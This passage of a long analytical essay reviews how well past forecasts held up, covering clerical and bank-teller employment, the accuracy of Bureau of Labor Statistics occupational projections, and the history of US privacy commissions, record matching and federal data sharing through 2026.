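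Roessner's forecasts were further off. American banks employed about 1.8 million people in the early 2000s, and around two-thirds of them did office support work, so banks had roughly 1.2 million clerical workers. He had forecast 824,000. Insurers and their agents had roughly 900,000, against his forecast of 568,000. These definitions do not match his exactly, but the differences are too small to explain the gaps. The two breakthroughs in his forecast also came late. The dictation software of 1997 came five years after his date and replaced few clerks, and programs that write software did not arrive until the 2020s.

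In 2000, then, the absolute decline that Hunt and Hunt had called extremely unlikely had not happened. But their forecast of growth was already failing. Leaving out cashiers, clerical employment grew by about 12% between 1983 and 1995, while total employment grew by about 24%. They had written that it was "extremely difficult to believe" that clerical jobs could grow much more slowly than average over the next decade. Clerical jobs grew half as fast. (The Bureau's own projections made a similar mistake, and secretaries are the clearest case of it.)

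The decline they had ruled out began after 2000. The table shows about three million fewer clerical workers in 2023 than in 2000. A separate survey of employers, which leaves out cashiers but counts more kinds of office job, shows a steeper fall, from about 22.9 million to about 18.5 million. Clerical workers' share of employment is now about 12%, close to what Leontief and Duchin forecast for 2000, so they were nearly right about the size of the decline but more than twenty years too early.

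Typists came closest to the pattern that the task-based forecasts described. Their number fell from almost a million in 1982 to well under 100,000 by the 2020s. Typing was a typist's whole job, so typists had little work left once machines made typing easier and let managers do their own. The method worked worst for jobs that combined many tasks, because when a machine sped up one task, people could spend more time on the others.

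### Bank tellers

Leontief and Duchin forecast that the number of bank tellers would fall from 494,000 in 1982 to 404,000 in 1995. Hunt and Hunt declined to make a forecast, calling the outlook "extremely cloudy" because customers used cash machines mostly for withdrawals and nobody knew whether they would give up dealing with a human teller.

By 2010 the United States had about 400,000 cash machines, yet it still had more than half a million bank tellers, slightly more than in 1980. The economist James Bessen explained that the average city branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 but only about 13 in 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened about 43% more of them. As a result, the number of tellers in city branches fell by about 7% (0.65 × 1.43 ≈ 0.93), instead of the 35% it would have fallen without the new branches. The remaining tellers also spent more time selling loans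 and credit cards.

The example supports Hunt and Hunt's point about demand, but it does not isolate the effect of cheaper branches. Federal and state governments were removing limits on where banks could open branches during the same years, so some of the new branches would have opened anyway.

Then customers began to pay bills and deposit cheques by phone, and banks stopped adding branches and started closing them. By 2023 there were about 350,000 tellers, roughly a third fewer than in 2010. The number fell below Leontief and Duchin's figure of 404,000 around 2020, some 25 years after the date they forecast. Most of the decline came from phones, which removed customers' reason to visit a branch at all, rather than from the cash machines Leontief and Duchin had in mind.

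### Why the decline came late

Bessen has found a similar rise and fall in older industries. In American textiles, steel and car making, employment grew for decades even as machines cut the labour needed for each unit, because lower prices brought in many new buyers. Once most people had as much cloth or as many cars as they wanted, further price cuts added few sales, and further automation began to reduce employment. As in the insurance example, what mattered was the elasticity of demand, which started high and fell below the level that keeps the number of workers steady. This pattern fits tellers well. Because the elasticity changes over time, neither side in the 1980s could have settled the argument with a single figure for it.

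David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, improved the part of the calculation about tasks. In 2003 he, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used official job descriptions to sort American work since 1960 into routine and non-routine tasks. Routine tasks, such as copying figures or filing by date, follow steps that a programmer can write down. The researchers found that industries that adopted computers faster cut back more on routine tasks and did more problem-solving and work with people.

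This explains why Roessner was wrong to assume even savings. Computers replaced file clerks and typists but made many analysts and managers more productive. Jobs such as cleaning and caring for the sick changed little, because their physical and personal tasks were hard to program. Employment therefore grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale while the middle shrank, a pattern that economists call job polarization. By Autor's count, four middle-paid groups (office, sales, production and machine-operating workers) fell from 60% of American employment in 1979 to 46% in 2012. The line between tasks computers could and couldn't do depended on the computers of those decades, though, and language models now do many writing tasks whose steps no one could write down.

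Roessner wanted governments to look twenty years ahead so that schools and training programmes had time to adjust. Hunt and Hunt asked what jobs the government would train bank clerks for, and what those clerks would do until the breakthroughs arrived. Their caution was sound for people already at work. A clerk who was 40 in 1986 could expect to spend most of the rest of her career in an occupation that was still growing, and retraining her in the 1980s would have cost money for little benefit. Their caution made less sense for school-leavers, because someone who became a clerk at 20 in 1986 was 34 when clerical employment began to fall, with about thirty years of work left.

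## Official projections of occupations and how they scored

In 1986, the Bureau of Labor Statistics was publishing projections for hundreds of occupations, including office jobs, ten to fifteen years ahead. It based the career advice in its *Occupational Outlook Handbook* on them. These are the most useful forecasts from the period for judging a method, because they give numbers and dates, the Bureau explains how it calculates them, and they have been checked against events. According to a Bureau reading list, its journal has published such comparisons since at least 1969.

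### From population to occupations

The basic method has hardly changed since the late 1970s, according to the handbook of methods of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It has six steps, which the Bureau may repeat until the results fit together:

1. **Labour force.** The Bureau starts with the Census Bureau's population projections and estimates what share of each age and sex group will have or want a job.
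2. **The whole economy.** A model of the economy turns this labour force into total output, assuming full employment in the target year.
3. **Final demand.** The Bureau divides total output among the goods and services that households, companies, governments and foreign customers will buy.
4. **Industry output.** The Bureau uses input-output tables, as Leontief and Duchin did, to work out how much each industry must produce.
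5. **Industry employment.** An equation estimates the hours of work each industry needs from its output, its wages relative to its prices, and the passage of time.
6. **Occupations.** The Bureau multiplies each industry's employment by its staffing ratios to get the number of workers in each occupation.

*How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay 2020) illustrates the last step with airlines, where 13.9% of workers were ticket agents in 2019. Suppose the first five steps project that airlines will employ 500,000 people in ten years. If the ticket agents' share stays the same, there will be 69,500 of them. If an analyst thinks online booking will cut that share by a fifth, the projection falls to 55,600.

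New technology affects the figures at three points. In step four, the Bureau revises its tables when industries change what they buy from one another, for example when offices buy more software and less paper. In step five, the time term in the equation carries forward the past growth rate of an industry's labour productivity. In step six, analysts study each occupation and judge whether new machines or business practices will change its share of the workers in each industry. This step depends most on personal judgement.

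The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment in its projections, so they cannot be used to predict mass unemployment or an overall shortage of workers. They estimate which jobs people will have if nearly everyone who wants a job can find one.

### Right direction, too little movement

The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that American employment would grow by 15.3% between 1988 and 2000. Employment grew by 21.7%, adding about 7.6 million more jobs than projected. Alpert and Auyer (2003) found in *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* that the Bureau still correctly predicted growth or decline for eight of nine broad groups of occupations. Its projection for clerical workers was only 3.4% too low.

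The detailed figures were much less accurate. Alpert and Auyer, both economists at the Bureau, checked 338 occupations and found an average error of 23.2%. The *Handbook* sorted occupations into six categories, from "decline" to "much faster than average". Of the 338, 87 ended up in the category the Bureau had projected, 100 were one category away, and 151 were at least two away. Assigning the Bureau's labels at random would have produced about 54 matches, so the Bureau did only moderately better than chance.

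Twelve occupations ended up at the opposite extreme from what the Bureau had projected. Ten grew much faster than average when the Bureau had expected them to decline. The other two, travel agents and electrical engineers, shrank when the Bureau had expected them to grow rapidly. The recorded number of electrical engineers fell partly because statisticians had moved computer engineers into a separate category.

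The Bureau got the direction of change right for roughly 70% of the 338 occupations. Predicting growth for every occupation would have been right 69% of the time, since 232 of them grew. Declines were harder to predict, and the Bureau foresaw only 32 of the 106.

| Occupation and period | Projected change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Typists and word processors, 1984–95 | +3.5% | −28.1% |
| Typists and word processors, 1988–2000 | −6.2% | −51.1% |
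| Secretaries (except legal and medical), 1988–2000 | +13.2% | −2.0% |
| Professional occupations, 1984–95 | +20.6% | +35.9% |
| Cashiers, 1988–2000 | +13.2% | +42.4% |
| Hand packers, 1988–2000 | −11.8% | +60.5% |
| Travel agents, 1988–2000 | +54.1% | −6.2% |
| Bank tellers, 1988–2000 | +4.6% | +6.2% |

In 1984 the Bureau's analysts knew that word processors would reduce the need for typists, but they assumed that a great many workplaces already had the machines, so they did not expect the decline to speed up. As a result, the Bureau overestimated the number of typists in 1995 by more than 290,000. In the next set of projections to be evaluated, it forecast a loss of about 61,000 typist jobs by 2000, but the actual loss was about 503,000. The forecasters who counted tasks were closer on typists than the Bureau was.

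The Bureau's projection of the number of secretaries in 1995 was within 1% of the actual number. For 2000, it expected secretaries outside law and medicine to gain 385,000 jobs, the seventh-largest gain of any occupation, but the occupation lost 59,000. Each secretary could now work for several managers, and managers were doing more of their own typing and filing. The Bureau used the same method both times, so its accuracy for 1995 was a poor guide to its accuracy for 2000.

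The Bureau also misjudged which computer jobs would grow fastest. It expected the number of programmers to rise by 78% from 1984 to 1995, and the number of systems analysts and computer scientists by 64%. The actual increases were 27% and 181%. Cheaper hardware and better software created a lot of computer work, but they also let ordinary users do some of what programmers had done.

### Why the projections moved too little

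To find the source of the errors, Alpert and Auyer recalculated the projections for 2000 twice. Using the actual employment in each industry with the Bureau's projected staffing ratios barely reduced the average error, from 23.2% to 22.6%. Using the actual staffing ratios with the Bureau's projected industry employment reduced it to 9.3%. Most of the error therefore came from the sixth step, where analysts used their judgement to project the staffing ratios.

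The Bureau's guidelines encouraged caution. In the 1984 round, analysts adjusted a staffing ratio by 1% to 4% for a "small" change and by 20% or more for a "very significant" one. Between 1988 and 2000, typists' share of all American jobs fell by 60%. By the 1994 round, the Bureau had raised the adjustments to 10% for a small change and at least 50% for a very significant one.

The analysts also overestimated some effects of automation, so caution does not explain all their errors. They expected bar-code scanners to hold down the number of cashiers and machines to replace people who packed boxes by hand, but both occupations grew quickly. In offices, they underestimated the effects of automation. A simple correction, such as doubling every expected effect of technology, would have improved the projections for typists but worsened those for packers.

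Some projections were accurate because their errors cancelled out. The projection of bank tellers for 2000 was 1.6% off. It would have been 18.3% off if it had used the actual size of each industry, or 15.2% off if it had used the actual staffing ratios instead. The labour force projection of 141.1 million was close to the actual 140.9 million for the same reason, as Stekler and Thomas (2005) showed in *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000*. The Census Bureau had underestimated the population, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics had overestimated the share of people who would work, especially among women. With the correct population, the projection would have been 3.8 million too high.

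*Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, 1997) includes a rule of thumb from Neal Rosenthal, who ran the Bureau's projections office. An error is not significant if people would have made the same choice with a perfect figure. By this rule, the tellers projection was good enough for anyone planning a career in a bank. But a college that added secretarial courses in 1990 because the Bureau expected so many new jobs would probably have chosen differently with a perfect figure.

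The score can also depend on which survey the actual figures come from. In *How accurate are recent BLS occupational projections?* (1991), Bishop and Carter examined the Bureau's record on broad occupational groups. John Bishop later argued that the Bureau systematically underestimated the growth of skilled work. By his count, professional, technical and managerial jobs supplied 58.3% of employment growth between 1984 and 1995, compared with 35.5% in the projections. The Bureau replied that he had used a household survey, whose categories did not match its own. In the employer survey it had used for the projections, the figure was 38.5%. By that measure the Bureau was nearly right about skilled workers' share of job growth, and underestimated their numbers mainly because it underestimated total job growth.

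### Comparison with simple rules

An error of 23% is hard to judge without knowing how well a simpler method would have done. Nobody else made comparable projections, so Stekler and Thomas, working under contract for the Bureau, built benchmarks from data available in 1988. One, naive extrapolation, assumed that each industry would grow as fast from 1988 to 2000 as it had from 1976 to 1988. Another assumed that each industry or occupation would keep its 1988 share of all jobs.

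The extrapolation did about as well as the Bureau for 174 industries. Stekler and Thomas ranked the industries by projected growth and compared that order with the actual one, using a correlation that equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. Both methods scored 0.64. The Bureau identified 12 of the 20 fastest-growing industries, and the extrapolation 13. The Bureau's average error was 18.8%, against 24.6% for the extrapolation, but most of this advantage came from small industries. When Stekler and Thomas weighted industries by size, the errors were 13.6% and 14.4%.

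They concluded that in most cases the Bureau's projections were about as accurate as naive extrapolation. The main exception was the nine broad groups of occupations, where the Bureau's average error was 5.9%, compared with 13.8% for extrapolation. They could not extrapolate the 338 detailed occupations, because the definitions of some had changed since 1976. The Bureau's ranking of those occupations scored 0.43, well below its score for industries.

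The Bureau has since adopted this kind of test. Its *Methods of Projections Evaluation* sets out a simple baseline for each part of the projections, starting with the 2012–22 evaluation. For occupations, the baseline assumes that every occupation keeps its share of total employment. This is a reasonable choice, since for the nine broad groups in 2000 that assumption was more accurate than continuing past trends.

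### Has the record improved?

Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, concluded that the Bureau had projected broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. The next evaluation also showed little improvement, with an average error for detailed occupations of 24.0% in the projections for 1995 and 23.2% in those for 2000.

The newer evaluations measure the mix of jobs. For each occupation, the Bureau takes the gap between its projected and actual share of employment, then adds up the gaps. Half of that sum is the percentage of jobs that would have to move to a different occupation for the projected mix to match the actual one. The no-change rule's score also shows how much the mix actually changed. The table uses Stekler and Thomas's figures for 1988–2000 and half the sums in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Projections Evaluation* for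 2012–22 and 2014–24.

| Period | Projected growth in jobs | Actual growth | Jobs in the wrong occupation: Bureau | Jobs in the wrong occupation: no-change rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–2000 | 15.3% | 21.7% | 7.6% | 8.4% |
| 2012–22 | 10.8% | 13.2% | 8.6% | 8.9% |
| 2014–24 | 6.5% | 12.9% | 9.8% | 10.6% |

The Bureau's projections were more accurate each time, but its detailed work reduced the error from assuming no change by less than a tenth. The periods differ in length and in the occupations they cover, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The Bureau attributes much of the low growth figure for 2014–24 to the recoveries after the 2008 recession and the pandemic.

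In its 2014–24 projections, the Bureau correctly predicted growth or decline for 19 of 22 broad occupational groups (86%). Four groups shrank, so predicting growth for every group would have been right for 18. The Bureau projected the shares of jobs in office work and factory production, which had long been falling, more accurately than a rule that assumes no change in share. For office work, the Bureau's projected share was off by 1.4 percentage points and the rule's by 2.1. For management, the Bureau did slightly worse than the rule.

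This record also has gaps. The Bureau did not score its projections for 2010–20, because the pandemic had distorted the 2020 data. When it scored those for 2014–24, it left out the labour force and the economy as a whole.

Heppner (2024), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, estimated that the Bureau usually gets the direction of change in the job mix right but has historically missed the amount by a factor of two to three. The figures for 2000 support this for detailed occupations. The Bureau expected 39 of the 338 detailed occupations to grow by more than 30%, and 107 did. It expected the 20 occupations with the largest losses to lose an average of 58,000 jobs each, but the 20 that actually lost the most jobs lost an average of 130,000.

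The estimate does not hold for broad groups. According to calculations from Alpert and Auyer's figures, the Bureau projected that 3.4% of jobs would shift among the nine groups between 1988 and 2000, and 3.1% did. For 1984–95 it projected 2.6%, and the actual shift was 4.1%, still well under twice the projection. Errors in opposite directions largely cancel within a group. Among clerical workers, for example, the overestimate of secretaries helped offset the underestimate of bill collectors.

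Some of the shortfall in detailed occupations is also unavoidable. A forecaster who gives a best guess for every occupation will predict fewer extremes than occur, because some occupations will grow or shrink unexpectedly and nobody knows which. For travel agents, for example, the Bureau was right that people would travel more, but it did not foresee that they would book their trips on the internet.

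Heppner's most striking example is data scientists, whose numbers grew by 553%, though the Bureau had projected 23%. Data scientists got their own category in official statistics only in the 2018 revision, so some of the growth probably came from relabelling people who already did similar work.

The Bureau's analysts may not have made full use of what people already knew about automation. Atalay, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, compared the Bureau's projections for 2010–20 with what had happened by 2019. They explained 25.6% of the variation in how fast occupations grew relative to the workforce, up from 16.3% in the previous decade. He then added ratings by two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, of how easily machines could take over each of 702 occupations. Together, the projections and ratings explained about a third of the variation. Atalay fitted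 this combination after the results were in, so it would probably do less well on a new decade.

Heppner recommends that the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish ranges. The Bureau's projections for 1984–95 had high, moderate and low versions, but hardly anyone used the high and low ones, and the Bureau dropped them starting with the projections for 1996–2006. It still publishes a single figure for each occupation. It also still adjusts conservatively for new technology, now including AI, and only where it finds the evidence convincing.

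## Privacy forecasts built on the incentives of record keepers

The bodies that studied privacy published almost no projections. They asked what an organisation would want to do once it held records on millions of people and could easily search or combine them. They based their answers mostly on what they saw at agencies and companies that already had computers.

### The 1973 committee and the dragnet

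The HEW committee noted that buying a computer, writing its programs and converting paper files was expensive, but each extra search cost little. Managers who had already paid for a system therefore had a reason to use it as much as possible. The committee also expected the specialists who ran the computers to favour new uses of data, whatever those uses were worth. Cheap searching led to what the committee called "dragnet behavior", or screening everybody to find a few people.

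Its example was the National Driver Register, a federal list of people whose driving licences a state had denied or withdrawn. Before the register existed, a state had to ask every other state about an applicant, so it asked only about suspicious ones. With the register, checking everyone was easier than picking out the suspicious cases. The computer produced about 5,000 possible matches a day. Clerks cut these to about 500, and about three-quarters of those were correct. The 125 or so people wrongly matched each day might have to prove that they had not lost a licence, and at least one state put the whole burden of proof on them.

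The committee considered a government "master file" of dossiers on nearly everybody "currently remote", because files differed in structure and organisations guarded their own records. But it thought that smaller systems could have some of the same effects. For example, a health agency within HEW kept lifelong medical records on about 14,000 people in and around an Indian reservation in the Southwest. When someone came in with an injury, the doctor could see which routine tests the patient had skipped and press the patient to take them. By the time the system was about three years old, its managers had already added "high risk" categories that were not in the original design.

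To limit such uses, the committee proposed five principles, now known as fair information practices:

- No organisation should keep a secret system of personal records.
- People should be able to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People should be able to stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People should be able to correct or amend their records.
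- Organisations should make sure that their data are reliable enough for the intended use, and guard against misuse.

The committee also opposed giving every American a standard identifying number, either then or "in the foreseeable future". It feared that when someone dealt with one organisation that had an interest in controlling people, the others would be able to find out. The Social Security number was already starting to be used this way, so the committee wanted people to have a legal right to refuse to give theirs unless a federal statute required it.

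Its forecasts about computers themselves were less accurate. It expected trained specialists to keep control of them and saw "no dramatic breakthroughs" coming in the next few years. The first personal computers went on sale in 1975, and ten years later federal agencies had more than 100,000 small computers.

### The 1977 commission

In *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977), the Privacy Protection Study Commission argued that records had replaced personal acquaintance. A nineteenth-century shopkeeper gave credit to people he knew, but a credit card company dealt with strangers. It wanted to identify slow payers as well as people who never paid, so it had a reason to collect more and more detail. Organisations also checked what people said about themselves against other organisations' files. The commissioners noticed that a growing share of records belonged to organisations that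 had no direct dealings with the people described.

They expected detailed profiles to attract marketers, researchers and the police, and they warned that electronic payments could be used to track people's movements. To show how little protection people had, they described the case of Mitchell Miller, a Georgia businessman whom the Treasury suspected of making untaxed whiskey. His banks gave Treasury agents his records without telling him. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that he had no legitimate expectation of privacy in them, because they belonged to the banks.

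The commissioners nevertheless advised against extending the Privacy Act to companies. In *The Relationship Between Citizen and Government* (1977), their chapter on the act, they argued that customers who understood a company's record keeping could take their business elsewhere, while citizens could not choose another government. They also thought a general law would give the government an unprecedented role in monitoring information throughout society. They preferred separate rules for credit, insurance, medicine and other fields. They were implicitly forecasting that customers would learn what companies did with their data and that competition would then protect them.

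The commission wanted to close the loophole that the Interior Department had used, because a computer could find a person without searching for a name or identifier. Its example was a search for "all blonde, female Executive Directors of Federal Commissions". The commission proposed letting people see any record about them that a federal agency could find with reasonable effort.

Congress responded to the Miller ruling with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which usually requires federal agencies to notify bank customers and give them a chance to object before obtaining their records.

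### Record matching

In November 1977, four months after the commission reported, Joseph Califano, the Secretary of HEW, announced Project Match. His department, which had published the fair information practices in 1973, was now comparing the welfare rolls of 18 states and several other areas with federal payrolls to find government employees who were drawing welfare fraudulently. Finding the same people in two or more sets of computer records is called record matching.

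Lawyers at the Civil Service Commission objected that the government had not collected payroll records in order to detect welfare abuse. The Privacy Act normally required a person's consent for a new use of a record, but made an exception for any "routine use" compatible with the original purpose. The Defense Department declared the match a new routine use and released its files. The Civil Service Commission gave way too, reasoning that HEW could get the information anyway under the Freedom of Information Act. By March 1978 the project had identified 7,100 employees who might be ineligible for welfare, and officials had more information than they could follow up.

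Eight years later, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Electronic Record Systems and Individual Privacy* (1986) showed how far the practice had spread. Nobody in government collected the figures, so OTA surveyed the agencies, asking each for its ten largest systems of personal records. The totals are too low because the tax service, the Army and the Navy did not answer that question.

| Subject | OTA's finding |
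|---|---|
| Personal records | 3.5 billion, in 539 systems |
| Systems fully or partly on computer | 60% |
| Matches, 1980 to April 1985 | 553, in 110 programmes |
| Records compared in those matches | over 7 billion, counting repeats |
| Agencies that analysed costs and benefits before matching | 3 of 37 |
| Agencies that had audited the quality of their records | about 12% |
| Agency units with one privacy employee or fewer | 67 of 100 |

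The number of matches nearly tripled between 1980 and 1984, but computers had held most of the records well before then. Systems that were at least partly on computer contained more than 80% of federal personal records in 1975 and about 80% in OTA's survey. The two surveys covered different sets of systems, but they suggest that matching increased mainly because agencies changed how they used their records. Agencies were under pressure to save money, and congressional auditors had estimated that five welfare programmes had wrongly paid out about $867 million because recipients misreported their income and assets. In a 1979 poll, 87% of Americans thought it justified to check welfare rolls against employment records.

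Nobody knew how well matching worked. Agencies could give OTA detailed results for only a fifth of the matches. Among these, the share of "hits" that proved accurate ranged from 0.1% to 100%. OTA found no firm evidence that the savings exceeded the costs.

OTA also examined profiling, in which an agency looks for people who fit a chosen set of traits. Sixteen agencies reported profiling, but none could supply information on how it had developed or tested its profiles. The best-known example, which did not need a computer, was the profile that drug agents used at airports. Its traits varied by city and at times included nervousness, a one-way ticket, getting off the plane last and Hispanic origin. In Detroit, agents found drugs in 77 of the 96 encounters in which they searched someone, but that rate leaves out people they stopped and did not search.

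### A national database without a national data centre

In 1965 a social science council proposed a National Data Center to hold statistics from every federal agency. Congress held hearings for three years and rejected the proposal. The committees accepted that scattered files were inefficient, but thought they were easier to oversee than a central store.

OTA concluded in 1986 that linking the scattered files was "leading rapidly to the creation of a de facto national database" on most Americans, with the Social Security number as its index. It also found that the new uses of records had eroded the protections of the Privacy Act. The act relied on individuals to watch over their own records, but agencies were now exchanging whole systems of records at a time. They announced these exchanges in the *Federal Register*, a government publication that few citizens read. The White House budget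 office, which Congress had made responsible for enforcing the act, was also promoting record matching. Officials whose job was to catch fraud decided when to match records, and they had little reason to consider privacy.

OTA gave Congress four options:

- It could do nothing and leave the matter to judges and agencies.
- It could pass rules for particular problems, such as matching, profiling or the use of the Social Security number.
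- It could strengthen oversight, perhaps by creating an independent data protection board.
- It could order a broader study of information policy.

OTA did not choose among the options, but it said that under the first, doing nothing, Congress would in effect be endorsing the national database.

### The laws that followed

Congress chose the second option. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires agencies to have a written agreement before most matches that involve federal benefits or payrolls. A board inside each agency must approve the agreement, which normally includes an estimate of costs and savings. Before an agency cuts off someone's benefits because of a match, it must check the information independently and give the person a chance to contest it. That rule addresses the problem of the 125 drivers a day. But the act exempts many law enforcement and tax matches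 and does not cover profiling within a single file. Congress did not create a data protection board.

The committee's warning about the Social Security number was right, but Congress rejected most of its advice on the subject. The Privacy Act let people refuse to give the number to government agencies unless a federal law or an older rule required it. Congress then kept adding requirements. In 1981 it required numbers for everyone in a household that received food stamps, and in 1986 it required them for children aged five or over whom parents claimed on their tax returns. Most Americans now receive a number as babies.

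Results were better on secret files and people's right to see their own records. By 1979 federal agencies had received more than two million requests from people to see their records and had granted over 96% of them, though some agencies had let employees and clients see their files before the Privacy Act. Companies that trade in personal data had no general duty to show people their records until California imposed one in 2020. This comparison suggests that the act, and the warnings that led to it, prevented some secrecy in federal files. The act was much less effective at stopping agencies from using records for new purposes.

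Some warnings also stopped particular projects. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Defense Department began a research programme called Total Information Awareness, which aimed to search government and commercial records for signs of terrorism. Critics compared it to the national dossier system that earlier commissions had feared. Congress cut the programme's funding in 2003, though some of the research continued in intelligence agencies.

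Other countries applied fair information practices more widely. The German state of Hesse passed a data protection law in 1970, and Sweden passed one in 1973. The IT Law Wiki therefore overstates American influence when it calls the American principles of 1973 the basis of all later codes on collecting information, including the privacy guidelines that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 1980. The European Union adopted common rules in 1995 and replaced them with the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. The regulation covers companies as well as governments, and independent authorities enforce it.

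These laws did not remove the temptation to match records. OTA found that Canada and all the countries of Western Europe were increasingly matching records to detect fraud, although several already had data protection laws. But European judges have had firmer grounds to intervene. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped the government from using SyRI, a system that combined records from many agencies to predict who might commit welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life.

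### Companies, brokers and inference

The 1977 commission was wrong about competition. Websites and phone apps began to offer free services and earn money from advertising, which pays better when the seller knows more about the audience. Their users could rarely tell what they were giving up. In 2008 two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that reading the privacy policy of every website they visited would take an American about 244 hours a year.

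Data brokers, which buy, combine and sell personal information, are an even clearer exception. Most people have never dealt with one, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. The Federal Trade Commission studied nine brokers in 2014 and found that one had 3,000 pieces of information on nearly every consumer in the United States. The privacy commission could have foreseen this, because it had pointed out that organisations with no direct relationship to a person held more and more of the records. The HEW committee gave better advice when it proposed a single code for public and private systems.

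The United States still has no such general code, but states have begun to pass their own rules. Since August 2026, data brokers in California have had to process deletion requests that residents make through a single state website.

The commission was right that electronic records would make it possible to track people, but phone records turned out to reveal more than payment records. In a 2011 robbery investigation, the FBI obtained 12,898 location points for one man, covering 127 days, from his phone companies. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that investigators generally need a warrant for such records and declined to extend the Miller decision to them. Government agencies have been able to avoid asking a judge by buying location data from brokers.

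All the privacy bodies underrated inference, meaning conclusions about facts that a person never disclosed. The HEW committee came close to recognising the problem when it warned that statistics about "high risk" groups could lead to unfair treatment of individuals, but its principles protect recorded information. In 2013 researchers analysed the Facebook "likes" of 58,000 volunteers. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85% of the time, and it did slightly better at telling gay men from straight men. Few of the volunteers had liked anything that explicitly stated their politics or sexuality. A right to correct records does little for people who don't know that a company has made such a guess about them.

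Inference also weakened the case against a universal number. In 2000 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that postal code, date of birth and sex could together single out 87% of Americans. A later study put the figure at 63%. Anyone with two files containing those details can link many of the people in them without a Social Security number.

The committee also underestimated the risk of theft. It thought a well-defended computer was safer than a filing cabinet, and worried more about employees who misused their access. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Federal Government Information Technology Management Security and Congressional Oversight* (1986), about 80% of agencies did not encrypt sensitive information. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people, including unencrypted Social Security numbers, from its personnel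 office.

### Federal records in 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". It directed agencies to share unclassified records with one another and required "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated purpose was almost the same as the one agencies gave for matching records in the 1980s. Immigration enforcement soon became a major use of the shared records.

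In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to help immigration officers find people's addresses, and its acting head resigned. Immigration officers asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and in August the IRS supplied about 47,000. A federal judge in Washington halted the transfers in November. She found that they probably broke the law on the confidentiality of tax returns, which Congress had tightened in 1976 after the Watergate scandal. In February 2026 the IRS admitted that it had disclosed some taxpayers' information improperly. The same month, an appeals court refused to block the agreement in a separate lawsuit.

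The health department gave immigration authorities data on millions of people enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria barred the authorities from using the data for immigration enforcement in the 20 states that had sued. In December he allowed the sharing of basic details, such as the addresses of immigrants without legal status, but kept the ban on sharing health information.

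Social Security records went to the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team the President had set up. A district judge blocked its access, but in June 2025 the Supreme Court allowed it while the lawsuit continued. In January 2026 the Justice Department told the court that members of the team had shared data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved. The HEW committee identified this risk in 1973, when it wrote that the problem was preventing "authorized" access for "unauthorized" purposes.

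In 2025 the Department of Homeland Security also connected its immigration-status system to Social Security records. State officials can now check the citizenship of whole lists of voters by Social Security number. Election officials in Travis County, Texas, found that about a quarter of the voters the system flagged as possible non-citizens had already proved their citizenship. The driver register's probable matches in 1973 had about the same error rate.

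These transfers fit OTA's forecast of a de facto national database, since agencies are using Social Security numbers to link separate systems. But OTA expected this to happen "rapidly", and about forty years passed before a president ordered sharing across the whole government. Congress had already created one national database by law in 1996, a directory of newly hired workers with wage records for most American employees, to find parents who owed child support.

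### Why this reasoning lasted

The privacy forecasts have held up better than most forecasts of machines and jobs because they did not depend on a particular device. OTA's 1981 forecast for bubble memory depended on that technology beating magnetic disks. The prediction that cheap searches would tempt agencies to screen everyone was true of magnetic tape in 1973 and is still true of online databases, because governments still want to catch fraud and voters still approve. The privacy bodies also studied organisations already using computers, so they did not have to guess how quickly a laboratory demonstration would spread.

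The privacy forecasters also had an easier task, because their predictions were less specific. Roessner forecast the number of bank clerks in 2000, which anyone could check. The HEW committee did not say how many people agencies would screen, or by what year. If Roessner had written only that banks would be tempted to replace clerks with machines, he would have been right too. OTA came closest to giving a date when it wrote "rapidly", and that part of its forecast was wrong.

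Incentive reasoning also works only for organisations the forecaster has thought of. The commissioners understood banks, insurers and welfare offices, but they did not imagine a company that would give its service away to collect data.

The forecasters could have made better use of the incentives they knew about. In 1973 the committee noted that organisations guard their records tenaciously and so are reluctant to share them. OTA paid less attention to that reluctance when it forecast rapid linking. Agencies have shared most when someone with authority over them insisted, as Califano did in 1977, Congress in 1984 and 1996, and the President in 2025. A forecaster who weighed the incentive to guard records against the incentive to link them would have expected linking to come in bursts, with the timing set more by politics than by the price of computers.

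## How often long-range technology forecasts come true

Nearly all the forecasts in the earlier sections concern computers, and most concern the United States. Except for the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections, they are also forecasts that someone had a reason to remember, so they may not be typical. Four studies avoid part of this problem by scoring long lists of forecasts at once.

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts judge which of the innovations had arrived. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) scored about 300 technology forecasts in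 work for the US Defense Department. Mullins, a member of that team, did a similar study for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation. Her *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) used only forecasts of ten years or more and added subjects such as population and the economy. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected forecasts from the 1990s about what armies would have by 2020.

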